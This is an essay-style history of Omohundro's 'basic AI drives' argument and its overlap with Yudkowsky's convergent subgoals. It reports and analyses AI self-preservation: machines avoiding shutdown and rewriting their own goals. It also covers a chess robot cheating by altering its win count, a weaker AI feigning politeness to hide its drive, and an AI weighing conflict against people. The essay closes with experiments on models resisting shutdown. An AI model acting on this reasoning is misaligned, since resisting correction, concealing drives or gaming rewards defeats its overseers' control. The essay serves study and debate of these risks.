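In his talk, Omohundro lists three exceptions to the rule that machines protect their utility functions. He considers two of them unlikely. One is a machine with a goal about its own goal, such as wanting the utility function inside it to have the value zero. The other is a machine whose utility function takes up so much storage that it deletes the parts it doesn't expect to use.

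He finds the remaining exception more interesting, and credits it to Carl Shulman, who had commented on the paper. Suppose an enemy would gain 10 points by attacking a machine, and the machine could then strike back and make the enemy lose 30 points, but would lose 5 itself. Striking back after the attack gains the machine nothing, so a rational machine won't do it, and an enemy who knows this will attack. The machine can prevent the attack by changing its utility function to value revenge and letting the enemy inspect the change.

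Yudkowsky had considered a very similar case seven years earlier, in *Creating Friendly AI*, and concluded the opposite, that an AI does better to decide each time whether to hit back. In Shulman's case that flexibility is a disadvantage, because the enemy can do the same calculation and will be deterred only if the machine has made itself unable to back down. The machine changes its goals so that it can survive and continue to serve most of the goals it had before.

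### Seven years apart

Yudkowsky and Omohundro both say that survival serves many different goals. Yudkowsky spoke of minds in general, but his argument was about minds that already chose their actions by predicted consequences. Omohundro's main addition, and the part of his argument that is easiest to doubt, was a reason to expect other kinds of machine to turn into such minds.

Yudkowsky was more careful than Omohundro about exceptions, such as a finished task or another agent with the same goals. Omohundro's 2008 talk gives exceptions only to goal protection, not to self-protection. His example makes this gap hard to notice. In 2007 he suggested that a chess program's utility might be the total number of games it wins, and there is always another game to win. If the robot's goal were to win one particular tournament, it would have no reason to prevent itself from being unplugged after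 the tournament.

Yudkowsky and Omohundro differed most in how worried they were. Yudkowsky was calm about convergent subgoals as long as programmers chose the final goal carefully. Omohundro told his Memphis audience that a chess robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". A programmer who writes a chess program doesn't think he is choosing the final goal of a powerful mind, so he has no reason to take the care that Yudkowsky recommended.

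Their remedies are more alike. Omohundro said in San Francisco that the choice of utility function was the critical issue, and compared making that choice to making a wish in a story about a genie. He showed a list of human values that people might build into machines. He was also pleased by some of the drives, and thought the creative one could lead machines to music, love and poetry.

Omohundro warned that a chess robot whose goal is to increase its register of wins can cheat by changing the number instead of playing. Like Yudkowsky, he would define the goal by what happens in the world.

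Omohundro could have got the idea from Yudkowsky. He was on the advisory board of the Singularity Institute, which had published *Creating Friendly AI*, and he began his talk at its 2007 conference with a quotation from Good that Yudkowsky had mentioned. Ben Goertzel, one of the three editors of the volume containing *The Basic AI Drives*, had praised *Creating Friendly AI* in a blurb as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. Omohundro's phrase in San Francisco, "subgoals for almost any underlying fundamental goal", is practically a definition of convergent subgoals.

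None of this shows that he had read the book. In his talks he traces the argument to von Neumann and the economists who followed him, and he thanks only Shulman for a particular idea about AI goals. He builds everything else on the theorem about wasted resources, which plays no part in Yudkowsky's argument for survival. He could easily have picked up the conclusion in conversation or worked it out from the economics in a short step, but the reasoning behind it looks like his own.

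### Red faces in the audience

Omohundro expected people to accept the argument and start designing safer systems, but many didn't. In his 2016 post about the chess player, he recalls that very clever people kept arguing against the idea, and says that videos of his older lectures show audience members standing up, red in the face and screaming.

But the sentence his nephew found so easy is about a single chess player. Someone can agree that this player should avoid being turned off and still doubt that almost every powerful AI will reason the same way. Since 2008, doubters have found several objections to the general claim.

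One objection is that chess programs don't operate in the world Omohundro describes. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, reads him as describing existing AI, and objects that a chess program's algorithms mean nothing outside the space of moves they search. This is true of ordinary chess programs, as it was of Samuel's draughts program. But Omohundro's claim was about sufficiently powerful systems, and his robot understands what a plug is. He invited the misreading by choosing chess, which computers already played so well without knowing anything else.

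Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined Omohundro's 2008 paper as one of five famous predictions about AI, along with those of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name. *AI prediction case study 5*, a version of their analysis posted online, classifies his claim as one about AI designs in general that rests on philosophical argument and expert judgement. In 2008 he had no machine to cite as evidence, so he had to rely on reasoning.

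Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, accepts that machines will have the drives but questions how dangerous they are. An AI that is certain to win a conflict with people has little reason to compromise. One that might lose has to compare fighting with what it could get by co-operating. Suppose it values victory at 100, defeat at 0 and a peaceful arrangement at 40. It will fight if its chance of winning is above 40 percent, and otherwise make a deal. A weaker machine is therefore less dangerous because it is less likely to win a fight and also less likely to start one.

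The same calculation applies to the off switch. Openly guarding it is a kind of conflict, so a machine that expects to lose may do better to stay polite, like Yudkowsky's cheesecake builder. It would still have the drive Omohundro predicted, but people would see little evidence of it.

Mathematicians and computer scientists have also tried to make "almost any goal" precise, and have proved that in some simplified settings, most of the goals a machine could have are best served by avoiding deactivation. Suppose, for example, that a machine can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then bring about any one of nine others. If we rank the ten outcomes at random, being switched off comes top only one time in ten, so nine goals in ten give the machine a reason to stay on.

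The figure depends on how much the machine can do if it stays on. If staying on allowed only one outcome, being switched off would be better for half of all possible goals. A more capable machine has more outcomes to choose from, so being switched off is best for a smaller share of its possible goals. This fits Omohundro's emphasis on powerful systems.

But designers don't choose goals at random. A company that trains a machine to accept being switched off is deliberately looking for the tenth goal, and we can't tell how often it will fail just because the other nine are more numerous. Omohundro's definition allows for designers to counteract a drive but leaves open how hard that is. Thorstad's objection that other goals may outweigh survival adds to the uncertainty.

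Experiments haven't settled whether language models that resist shutdown do so to complete their task, because unclear instructions could explain much of this behaviour.
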